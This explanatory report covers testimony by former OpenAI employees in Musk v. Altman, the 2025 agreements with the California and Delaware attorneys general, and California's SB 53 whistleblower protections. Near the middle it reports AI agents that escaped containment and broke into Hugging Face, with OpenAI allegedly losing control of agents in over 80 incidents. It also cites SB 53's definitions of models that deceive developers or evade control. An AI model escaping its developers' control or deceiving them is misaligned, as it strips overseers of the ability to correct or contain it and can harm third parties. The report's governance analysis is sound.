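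The judge treated an article in *The Economist* by Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley more leniently. Both had sat on the board that fired Altman and had answered questions about the article in depositions (sworn interviews before trial). The judge let the jury hear those answers, but not McCauley reading from a *Wall Street Journal* report on the same events, because its author was not a witness.

OpenAI lost useful evidence by the same reasoning. Its witnesses could say that the company had consulted lawyers about Altman's dismissal, but not that a prominent law firm had investigated independently. They could also mention talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware about the restructuring, but not their outcome, because nobody from either office was going to testify and Musk's side would have had no one to cross-examine.

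The judge also excluded predictions of catastrophe. Musk had hired Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, as an expert on AI safety. The judge allowed him to testify that AI is powerful, that it carries substantial risks, and that companies have strong incentives to pursue AGI despite those risks. She barred his fourth opinion, that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody addressed them. Russell had cited other people's estimates of the probability of human extinction, and Musk's lawyers confirmed that he did not adopt those figures as his own. She ruled that an expert may not simply repeat what others have said, and that the figures could also unfairly prejudice the jury. New York's council speaker later asked the companies for estimates of this kind.

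When OpenAI renewed its objection to Russell's testimony during the trial, Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety of AI", according to Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman — Day 4*. Steven Molo, a lawyer for Musk, called it ironic that a company supposedly devoted to AI safety wanted to stop jurors from hearing about extinction. "It is also ironic that your client is developing the same technology," she replied. Musk still raised some of these concerns. When a lawyer asked him to explain AGI, he included a warning about how close it was, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

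These limits mattered a great deal for former employees. Saunders had spent much of his Senate statement on what AGI might do and when it might arrive, but in Oakland a witness with the same background could testify only about how OpenAI had behaved.

### Rosie Campbell under cross-examination

Campbell testified on 7 May 2026, the eighth day of the trial. She had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. The team was particularly worried that a handful of companies would end up controlling most of the world's AI capability.

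Musk's lawyers asked her mainly about changes she had seen at OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra reported her testimony that the company shifted its focus from research toward commercial products during her years there. After Altman's return in November 2023, she worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. During 2024 OpenAI dissolved her team and the superalignment team, where Saunders had worked. Managers told her she could look for another job inside the company, but she found none that would let her continue the work she cared about, and left. She told the jury that without such work it "would be difficult to achieve the mission".

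Campbell's dates and team names are easy to verify, and OpenAI had no reason to dispute them. It is less clear what they prove, because a company can close a safety team and move its members to other groups, and whether safety suffers depends on what they do next. Campbell could testify about the closure and the openings she saw, but she was in a poor position to judge how much safety work OpenAI did after she left.

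Campbell also described a lapse in which Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India, through Bing, before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. The board reviews models before release. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Campbell said that the model itself posed no great risk. She objected because the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", and if people can skip a review when the stakes are low, they may also skip it when the stakes are high.

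Kokotajlo had complained about the same Bing tests in June 2024, and Microsoft denied the complaint at the time. Campbell's account carried more weight because she gave it under oath, with lawyers for both OpenAI and Microsoft in the room. It was also more modest, since she volunteered that the release was not very dangerous and limited her criticism to procedure, which is harder to dispute.

In a separate allegation, Molo contended that Altman had released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told colleagues that it didn't need one. On the day Campbell testified, Molo put this claim to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour. Schizer said no nonprofit board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. But he was an expert on nonprofit governance who was assuming Molo's facts were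 true, and he did not know whether they were.

OpenAI's lawyers then questioned Campbell, starting with money. They asked whether she understood that developing AI took enormous computing power, of the kind OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. She agreed that commercial AI products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

That answer has a basis in OpenAI's charter, which says OpenAI would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others reach a good outcome. An organisation that took this provision seriously might do safety research and policy work on a far smaller budget. But the answer may have sounded evasive to a juror, given that OpenAI's whole plan was to build AGI, and Campbell had conceded part of what OpenAI needed. Altman testified the following week that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money for safe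 and powerful AI. If building AGI was part of the mission, Campbell's evidence did little to rebut him.

Campbell's other concession was that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. She had seen only OpenAI from the inside. Her criticism still stood, because OpenAI can be more careful than xAI and still fall short of its own promises. The concession was more awkward for Musk, who was the lawyers' main target. The judge had ruled before the trial that xAI was highly relevant to Musk's credibility and financial incentives, and his own witness had now ranked his company's safety work below OpenAI's.

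Business Insider reported that she also had to explain why she had signed the 2023 staff letter calling for Altman's return. Almost everyone at OpenAI signed it, so her signature is weak evidence of what she thought of him. A critic can leave this kind of fact out of an open letter or a newspaper interview.

### Murati and Sutskever on Altman's honesty

Two far more senior former employees gave evidence about Altman himself. On 6 May the court played a recording of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer and, briefly during the 2023 crisis, its chief executive. She complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" and said that he had at times deceived her (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). The jury also saw texts the two exchanged during his brief removal. When Altman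 asked whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, Murati answered, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026).

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified in person on 11 May. Toner had already told the jury by video that the board's decision to fire Altman began partly with Sutskever, who had come to her with concerns. McCauley, also by video, said that directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them.

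These accounts are consistent, but they are less independent than they look. Sutskever had said in an October 2025 deposition that most of the screenshots in his memo to the directors came from Murati. The directors relied on both of them, so several witnesses were partly repeating one another's evidence. Murati and Sutskever have each since founded an AI company that competes with OpenAI. Murati's testimony about what Altman told her in person is still firsthand, and none of this makes it wrong.

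When Altman took the stand on 12 May, Musk's lawyers confronted him with what Murati, Sutskever and Toner had said, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he answered. He denied that anyone had stolen a charity, and testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI himself and pass that control to his children.

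### What the verdict decided

The jury reached its verdict on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation. The nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their role was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers had the final decision, and she adopted their finding the same day.

The verdict form had eight questions. MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) explained that the first ones, on the statute of limitations, could make the rest unnecessary. The limit was three years and Musk had filed in August 2024, so he was too late if he knew, or should have known, of the alleged breach before August 2021. Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* went through the completed form.

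| Claim | Defendants | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Altman, Brockman, the OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit) | The jury found the claim too late and did not consider whether anyone was at fault |
| Unjust enrichment | The same three, and OpenAI Group PBC (the for-profit company) | The jury found the claim too late and did not consider whether anyone was at fault |
| Aiding and abetting the breach | Microsoft | The jury skipped the question, as the form instructed, and the judge dismissed the claim |

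The jurors therefore never decided whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, or whether Altman and Brockman had breached one. They also did not decide OpenAI's arguments that the donations came with no charitable-trust restrictions, that Musk's delay had harmed the defendants, and that his own misconduct should bar him from winning.

The jury also did not have to decide whether it believed Campbell, Murati or Sutskever. The verdict depended on what Musk knew and when, and a researcher who joined OpenAI after he left its board in 2018 had nothing to add on that question. OpenAI won, but the court did not decide whether its former employees were right about the mission.

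Musk said the next day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and dismissed the outcome as a "calendar technicality", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). He is right that nobody ruled on the merits. But his post also said the only question was "WHEN they did it", and the jury had just decided that question against him.

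Musk's appeal looks unlikely to succeed. Appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's factual findings, and what Musk knew by August 2021 is a question of fact. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case on the spot. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, said successful grounds for such an appeal are very rare. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. If Musk won, the likely result would be a second trial, where Campbell could be questioned again about Bing in India.

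## Appeals to the California and Delaware attorneys general

On 11 April 2025, the twelve former employees filed the brief that the judge rejected. On 17 April, five of them joined a larger group in writing to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Unlike Musk, the attorneys general got OpenAI to accept written conditions on its restructuring.

### Why these two officials mattered

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation that holds its assets in California. A charity has no shareholders who can sue its directors, and members of the public usually can't sue them either, so state law gives that power to the attorney general. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit. For OpenAI that means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney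 general supervises charitable trusts in the state, including those of out-of-state nonprofits with assets there.

Both attorneys general can investigate, demand records and ask a court to stop a transaction that would harm the charity. They can do this whether or not a donor like Musk has the right to sue. They can also set conditions for not objecting to a restructuring, though they don't formally approve it. This gave them leverage over OpenAI, because a lawsuit from either state could have made it miss deadlines set by its investors.

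Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review on 9 October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, kept his inquiry separate from Musk's lawsuit. Tong reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* that Bonta's office declined to join because it did not see how the suit served the public interest. In April 2026, OpenAI itself asked both attorneys general to investigate Musk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

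### The letter of April 2025

More than 30 people signed Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), including ten who had worked at OpenAI. One of the ten, Page Hedley, a policy and ethics adviser there in 2017 and 2018, helped to organise the letter. The other nine were Scott Aaronson, Steven Adler, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger, Ryan Lowe, Girish Sastry, Nisan Stiennon and Anish Tondwalkar. The remaining signatories included three Nobel laureates (Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz) and several law professors, among them Lawrence Lessig, who had filed the rejected brief.

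Their legal argument started from OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which define its purpose as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Building AGI is only one way to pursue that purpose. Under Delaware case law, people who run a charity with a specific purpose have a special duty to advance it and protect the charity's assets. The signatories considered control over a leading AI company to be the nonprofit's most important asset, because no sum of money could buy the same influence over AGI elsewhere. Giving it up to fund health care and education, they argued, would therefore breach the directors' duty, even at a fair price. They compared the plan to a nuclear-safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

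OpenAI's main answer was that it needed the money. It told Bonta in May 2025 that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the nonprofit's role, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, an analysis by a journalist who had covered the dispute for a year. If so, the nonprofit might have kept control of a company with too little money to have much influence. The signatories had already argued in April that OpenAI had explained why investors disliked its profit caps, but not why the nonprofit also had to give up control. The outcome partly supported their argument, because OpenAI left the nonprofit in formal control, though with weaker powers, and SoftBank still approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment.

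The signatories named six safeguards that the plan would remove or put in doubt:

- Profit comes second to the charitable purpose.
- OpenAI's leaders have a legal duty to that purpose, which the attorneys general can enforce.
- Investors' profits are capped, and anything above the cap goes to the nonprofit.
- A majority of the board is independent.
- AGI, once built, belongs to the nonprofit.
- OpenAI will stop competing with, and start assisting, a careful project that is close to AGI.

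They asked the attorneys general to stop the plan and preserve all six. They also wanted the nonprofit's board to have its own staff, budget and information, and they wanted any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision to be removed.

The former employees brought little inside information to this case. All ten had left by the end of 2024, when OpenAI announced the plan, and the letter relied on corporate documents, old interviews, Altman's Senate testimony and press reports. These sources made the argument easy to check, but a law professor who had never worked at OpenAI could have written nearly all of it. The letter listed the plan's effect on two of the six safeguards as "unknown" and included 13 questions for the officials to investigate.

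### From the May reversal to the October agreements

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control after all. A week later the coalition sent a second letter, signed by Hedley and four people who had not worked at OpenAI. In it, the coalition argued that "control" could mean very little (Not for Private Gain, 2025).

The for-profit arm was then a limited liability company whose operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit. Directors of a public benefit corporation only have to balance the two. The nonprofit might be able to fire directors who favoured profit, but their replacements would have the same duty. Only shareholders with a significant stake can sue to enforce the public purpose, and the coalition knew of no reported case of one doing so. It asked the attorneys general to have the mission's priority written into the new company's certificate of incorporation,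 and to require either strong powers for the nonprofit or some other means of enforcement.

Negotiations continued through the summer. In early September, after reports of deaths linked to ChatGPT, the two attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter warning of "serious concerns" about the chatbot's safety, especially for children and teenagers. Associated Press' *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety* (2025) reported that they sent it after meeting the company's lawyers in Delaware. They told OpenAI that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely, so they were already using charity law to press for product safety.

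OpenAI signed the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, and Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day. The California and Delaware commitments largely match, but the memorandum also commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters in California and sends disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court.

### What the coalition asked for and what it got

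The table compares the April letter with the final terms. The coalition asked for nonprofit control without separating safety from the rest of the business, but the table gives each its own row because the outcomes differed so much.

| Demand of April 2025 | Terms of October 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit controls safety decisions | Its safety committee has an effective right of approval and can halt a model's release | Met |
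| The nonprofit controls the rest of the business | It alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, but it no longer manages the company | Partly met |
| The mission comes before profit | Directors must consider only the mission on safety and security; no such rule covers other decisions | Partly met |
| The attorneys general can enforce the mission | They can enforce the written commitments and the nonprofit directors' duties, but have little say over ordinary business decisions | Partly met |
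| Investors' profits stay capped | OpenAI abolished the caps; the nonprofit got a 26% stake worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares | Not met |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | The nonprofit has no such right | Not met |
| OpenAI keeps its promise to stop and assist | The company must publish the charter that contains the promise, but its certificate of incorporation does not include it | Partly met |
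| Most directors have no stake in the company | Most must be independent, but the company's own board decides who qualifies | Partly met |
| The nonprofit's board has staff, budget and information | The company must supply reasonable resources free of charge, and the safety committee's chair sees what its directors see | Met |
| Directors who undermined the decision leave | No such term | Not met |
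| The states oversee the changes | Regular meetings with both offices, and 21 days' notice before any change of control or of mission | Met |

The safety rule goes further than ordinary corporate law because it forbids directors to consider shareholders' returns at all when deciding safety questions. But nobody has published a definition of "safety and security issues". The Not for Private Gain coalition regretted in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the rule did not explicitly cover lobbying, where commercial interests can also conflict with the mission.

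The nonprofit's power to appoint the company's directors is weaker than it looks. When the deal closed, every nonprofit director except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. Shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

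The end of the profit caps is harder to judge, because OpenAI has never disclosed the full details. Under the old structure, the nonprofit reportedly held about 2% of the equity and the right to everything above the caps. Suppose, for illustration, that investors and staff together could have taken at most $1 trillion. If OpenAI's total value came to $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get about $20 billion under the old terms and $260 billion under the new ones. The two amounts would be equal at a total value of about $1.35 trillion. At $5 trillion, the nonprofit would get $4 trillion under the old terms and $1.3 trillion under the new ones.

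This leaves out the warrant and any dilution of the nonprofit's stake, but it shows that the nonprofit gained if OpenAI does moderately well and lost heavily if it succeeds on the scale its founders talked about. The warrant pays out only if the company's shares rise at least tenfold within 15 years. The coalition worried that this condition would give the nonprofit, which is supposed to slow the company down when necessary, a reason to favour speed.

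The coalition called the result a "substantial improvement" on the first plan but said it was still contrary to the mission. Todor Markov, who had harshly criticized Altman in his declaration, told Obsolete that the outcome was better than he had expected.

### How the commitments have worked so far

Kolter testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that his committee had formally requested two delays to model releases and caused others by asking for more data. This is some evidence against Weissman's view, though the quoted testimony gives no dates or reasons. In its September compliance report, Not for Private Gain (2026) rated the power to halt releases as "compliant" but found no public sign that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The coalition also could not tell whether the committee knew about earlier failures to contain AI agents before some of them broke into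 Hugging Face in July.

The coalition complained that OpenAI had not yet named a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had once worked there. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal's first year, called this the bare minimum because nine of the 11 directors still sat on both boards. The appointment does at least put a former employee with relevant expertise in a seat that the 2025 agreements created.

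Bonta could still reopen the deal, because his promise not to object depends on OpenAI having given him accurate information and left out no material facts. EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of Californian civic groups, asked him in May 2026 to revisit the agreement, arguing that evidence from the Musk trial suggested OpenAI had withheld important facts.

Instead, in November 2026 Bonta sued both the nonprofit and the company over the Hugging Face attack, under consumer protection and public nuisance law. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported his allegation that OpenAI had admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major lab had identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking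 court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Bonta also accused the company of stonewalling his subpoenas, so even an official who can demand documents may not get them quickly.

### Whether former employees changed the outcome

OpenAI reversed course 18 days after the April letter, and the final terms resemble some of the coalition's requests. The closest match is the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety questions. The coalition had asked in May that the certificate of incorporation state the mission's priority, and the certificate now contains a narrower version of that provision.

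But others were seeking similar changes, and several had started earlier. Jennings had been reviewing the plan for six months when the letter arrived, and her office attributes the May reversal to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. She also says that prioritizing the safety mission was one of her aims from the start. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, acknowledged changing the plan in discussion with the two states.

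A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had filed the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) with Bonta eight days before the former employees' letter. OpenAI sent a formal rebuttal, its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). EyesOnOpenAI describes itself as one of the driving forces behind the reversal, though advocacy groups, like elected officials, have an interest in claiming credit.

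Musk probably contributed too, though not in the way he wanted. The coalition's footnotes cite a *Financial Times* report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off his takeover bid. So two months before the letter, OpenAI already had a selfish reason to leave the nonprofit some control. Musk's lawsuit also made the first plan riskier to complete.

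Investors' deadlines gave OpenAI a reason to make concessions, because it needed the states' agreement soon, but they also meant the officials had to consider what would happen to a major employer if its funding fell through. The final terms fit this explanation fairly well. OpenAI agreed to safety oversight, which cost investors little at the time, and removed the profit caps, which could have greatly reduced their returns.

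The public documents show who asked for what and when, and what OpenAI signed, but not who persuaded whom. Drafts of the agreements, the officials' notes or the minutes of OpenAI's board might settle that, but none are public. On the evidence available, the reversal would probably have happened without the former employees, though their coalition may well have influenced the details of the safety rule. The former employees also helped attract attention. The Associated Press headline, *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion*, mentions only them, though they were fewer than a third of the signatories.

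Former employees played a smaller part in the campaign as it turned to detailed legal work. Hedley was the only former employee to sign the coalition's May 2025 letter and November 2025 statement, and the September 2026 report lists none. Two months later, Bonta used insiders' words against OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* quotes current and former OpenAI employees' warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

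## Open letters and the campaign for whistleblower protection in state law

In June 2024, ten months before the letter to the attorneys general, thirteen current and former lab employees asked AI companies to let staff warn the public about dangerous systems. Some of the thirteen soon took the demand to legislators. California has since passed a law that protects certain warnings to managers and government officials, but not warnings to the press.

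### The "Right to Warn" letter

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* appeared on 4 June 2024. Eleven of its thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The other six signed anonymously, four of whom still worked at OpenAI and two of whom had left.

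The four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter did so anonymously. This fits the signatories' complaint that staff feared retaliation, but it also means outsiders can't tell how senior the four were or what they had seen. Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signatories argued that AI companies know far more than anyone else about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work, but have only weak duties to tell governments. Employees could fill the gap, but their confidentiality agreements let them complain only to the company. Ordinary whistleblower law didn't help much because it focuses on illegal acts, and many AI risks were not yet regulated. If a lab in 2024 had been about to release a model that its own testers thought could help someone build a biological weapon, the release would probably have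 broken no law, so a tester who told a state official would have had no violation to report.

The signatories asked companies for four commitments:

- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no retaliation through vested equity
- an anonymous way for current and former staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- freedom to raise concerns in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected
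- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

Publishing confidential information is by far the hardest of these for a company to accept. The signatories limited this by agreeing that staff should use an anonymous process first, once an adequate one exists. But they didn't explain who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed. In practice the employee would decide alone, and the company would bear the consequences of a mistake.

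All four were requests for voluntary promises. OpenAI's exit agreements had become public less than three weeks earlier, so the signatories had good reason to want binding commitments.

### SB 1047 and the veto

California was already considering a bill that included whistleblower protection. State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. It would also have barred them from blocking or punishing employees' reports to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner that a model posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", even if nobody had broken a law.

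Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of the legislature on 22 August 2024, asking them to pass and sign SB 1047. In June they had wanted a right to go public as a last resort, but their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024) recommended the bill partly because it protected intellectual property by "only protecting disclosures to government officials". They may have changed their minds, but it seems more likely that they were backing what a legislature might pass.

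Saunders and Kokotajlo were also more specific than they had been in June. They wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-4 in India too early, in violation of its own safety procedures. Rosie Campbell's trial testimony later supported this. They conceded that none of the incidents they listed had caused catastrophic harm, but they attributed this to the weakness of the systems at the time rather than to good safety processes, which implied that those processes might not prevent such harm from stronger systems.

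Their best argument against OpenAI's opposition was that most of the bill's requirements matched promises that OpenAI and other developers had already made voluntarily, to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. The bill mainly added state fines for falling short. If OpenAI objected to the fines, its voluntary promises were worth less than they appeared, even if it had made them sincerely.

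On 9 September about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting the bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) named Hinton, Jan Leike and Rob Keele, the head of legal at xAI, among the signatories. The signatories called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. People who build and test models are well placed to judge whether testing is feasible, but they know much less about whether a law would slow innovation across the state, which was OpenAI's objection.

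Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of their use, and could give the public "a false sense of security". He did not mention the bill's whistleblower protections, so the veto is not evidence that he opposed them. The expert group he then set up recommended in June 2025 that the state protect whistleblowers, including employees, contractors and third parties.

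### How SB 53 became narrower

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, a lighter bill about transparency. This time advocacy groups led the campaign. The bill's sponsors were Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the July version. That version protected contractors as well as employees, and barred developers from gagging outside organisations that help them assess catastrophic risks.

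Amendments removed most of this at the end of the session. Between 2 and 5 September, they limited protection to employees whose jobs involve certain safety risks, as San Francisco Public Press found in an investigation published that December. The enacted law also has no clause for outside assessors.

It is still unclear who asked for the cuts. Wiener told the newspaper that he couldn't recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. His staff confirmed talks with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, and "technical assistance" from Anthropic, which later supported the bill, but neither fact shows who asked for the cuts. A year earlier, David Evan Harris had told the US Senate that lobbyists in Sacramento showed up at the last minute to make good language meaningless. The timing of the cuts fits his description.

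One change, however, broadened the definition of catastrophic risk. The July version required a threat of death or serious injury to more than 100 people, and the final law lowered the threshold to more than 50. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after his veto. Its protections took effect on 1 January 2026.

### SB 53 clause by clause

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information. Newer models have probably brought in others since, but companies seldom publish how much computing they use for training, so some employees may not know whether the law covers their employer.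 LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* is the most thorough account of the law's whistleblower clauses.

The law protects a "covered employee", meaning an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deadly losses of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, theft of a model that leads to injury or loss, and models that deceive their developer in ways that make a catastrophe materially more likely. A broad reading of the definition covers anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one covers only the part of the safety team that handles catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks most safety staff probably qualify, but a court may have to decide. Contractors, whom labs often hire to attack and test their models, do not qualify.

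The definition also does not mention former employees. They can no longer be fired, but a company can still sue them over a confidentiality agreement or leave them out of a share sale, and it is uncertain whether the law would protect them.

Covered employees need "reasonable cause to believe" one of two things. One is that the developer has violated the transparency rules in SB 53 itself. The other is that its work has created a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and that the danger comes from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk must be foreseeable and material. It must threaten more than 50 people with death or serious injury, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

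- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be a serious crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

San Francisco Public Press published a comparison stating that SB 53 gives no protection before harm occurs. This seems to be a misreading. Most of the "critical safety incidents" require that someone has already suffered harm, but that list determines which employees the law covers. Those employees may report a danger before it causes harm.

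The protection covers disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or fix the problem. The term "federal authority" is undefined, and LawAI warns that it may not include members of Congress.

A developer may not use a contract or policy to prevent such a disclosure, and may not retaliate. An employee who sues must show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons unrelated to the disclosure. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the punishment would frighten colleagues into silence. The employee can recover legal fees. The state can also fine the company, but only up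 to $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking the transparency rules.

Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, except any who are accused in them. The law does not explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify who made a report. Covered employees may use the channel if they believe in good faith that a danger exists, but they are protected against retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. An employee with a sincere but poorly founded concern could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified them and retaliated.

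Everyone else relies on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects all employees who report violations of law to a government agency or a manager. SB 53 broadened what that older law covers by making it illegal for a large developer to mislead the public about catastrophic risks or to break its own published safety framework. A designer or a salesperson who notices either violation is now protected when reporting it.

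### One danger and four people to tell

Imagine a safety researcher in San Francisco who tests a large developer's models for biological risks. An unreleased model gives her expert-level instructions for spreading a pathogen, including steps she can't find in any public source. The company plans to release it next week behind a filter she has seen fail. She reasonably believes that an attack using these instructions could kill hundreds of people.

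The law protects an employee who reports a concern to her manager, because he has authority over her, and the company may not demote or fire her for it. It would not protect her if she told only a friend on another team who had no power to investigate. She could also use the anonymous channel, but if only three people have seen the test results she is reporting, she won't stay anonymous for long.

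The manager does nothing, so she calls the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. The law protects this call too, and she could have made it without telling her manager. Her confidentiality agreement can't stop her. The call may not stop the release, because, as LawAI points out, the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law. She would do better to check whether the release breaches the company's published safety framework. If it does, the attorney general can seek a penalty, and colleagues who are not covered employees can also report the breach.

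Next she sends her results to an outside evaluator testing the same model. SB 53 does not protect her, because evaluators are not on its list of recipients. If sharing results with evaluators is part of her job, she has the company's permission, but she and her employer may later disagree about what it covered. A disagreement roughly like this arose over OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak in October 2026. The evaluator is also unprotected if it takes her results to the attorney general, because the protection for outside assessors is no longer in the law.

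Finally, she gives the same results to a journalist. SB 53 doesn't protect her for this, even though the danger is the same and she has already tried two official routes. The company could fire her for breaching confidentiality, and perhaps sue. The leak could also weaken her earlier protection. If she argued that the company had fired her for calling the attorney general, it would answer that it fires anyone who leaks confidential data, and the law allows that kind of independent reason.

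The final commitment in the "Right to Warn" letter addresses this situation, but SB 53 has no similar provision. Bloomberg's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* credits the law with banning confidentiality agreements that stop employees from speaking publicly. The ban covers only agreements that prevent protected disclosures, which do not include statements to the public.

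Protection also depends on details that have little to do with how serious the danger is. A contractor who found the same flaw would not have the protection for reporting a danger. The researcher would not have it either if she expected separate attacks that each killed ten people, because no single incident would pass the threshold. The law also leaves out cyberattacks that a person directs, however large, because it counts only those that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

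### New York and Illinois

New York left AI whistleblowers to its general law. An early version of the state's RAISE Act protected employees without using the word "whistleblower", as Whistleblower Network News reported in *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. Hinton was among the bill's best-known supporters. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and an amended final version in March 2026. The law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), covers published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, but lists no protection for employees.

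Whistleblowers probably lost little from this, because New York's general whistleblower law already protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It has no 50-person threshold and no list of qualifying job titles, and since 2022 it has covered former employees and many contractors. The researcher in the example would have stronger protection in New York than in California, though still none for going to a journalist.

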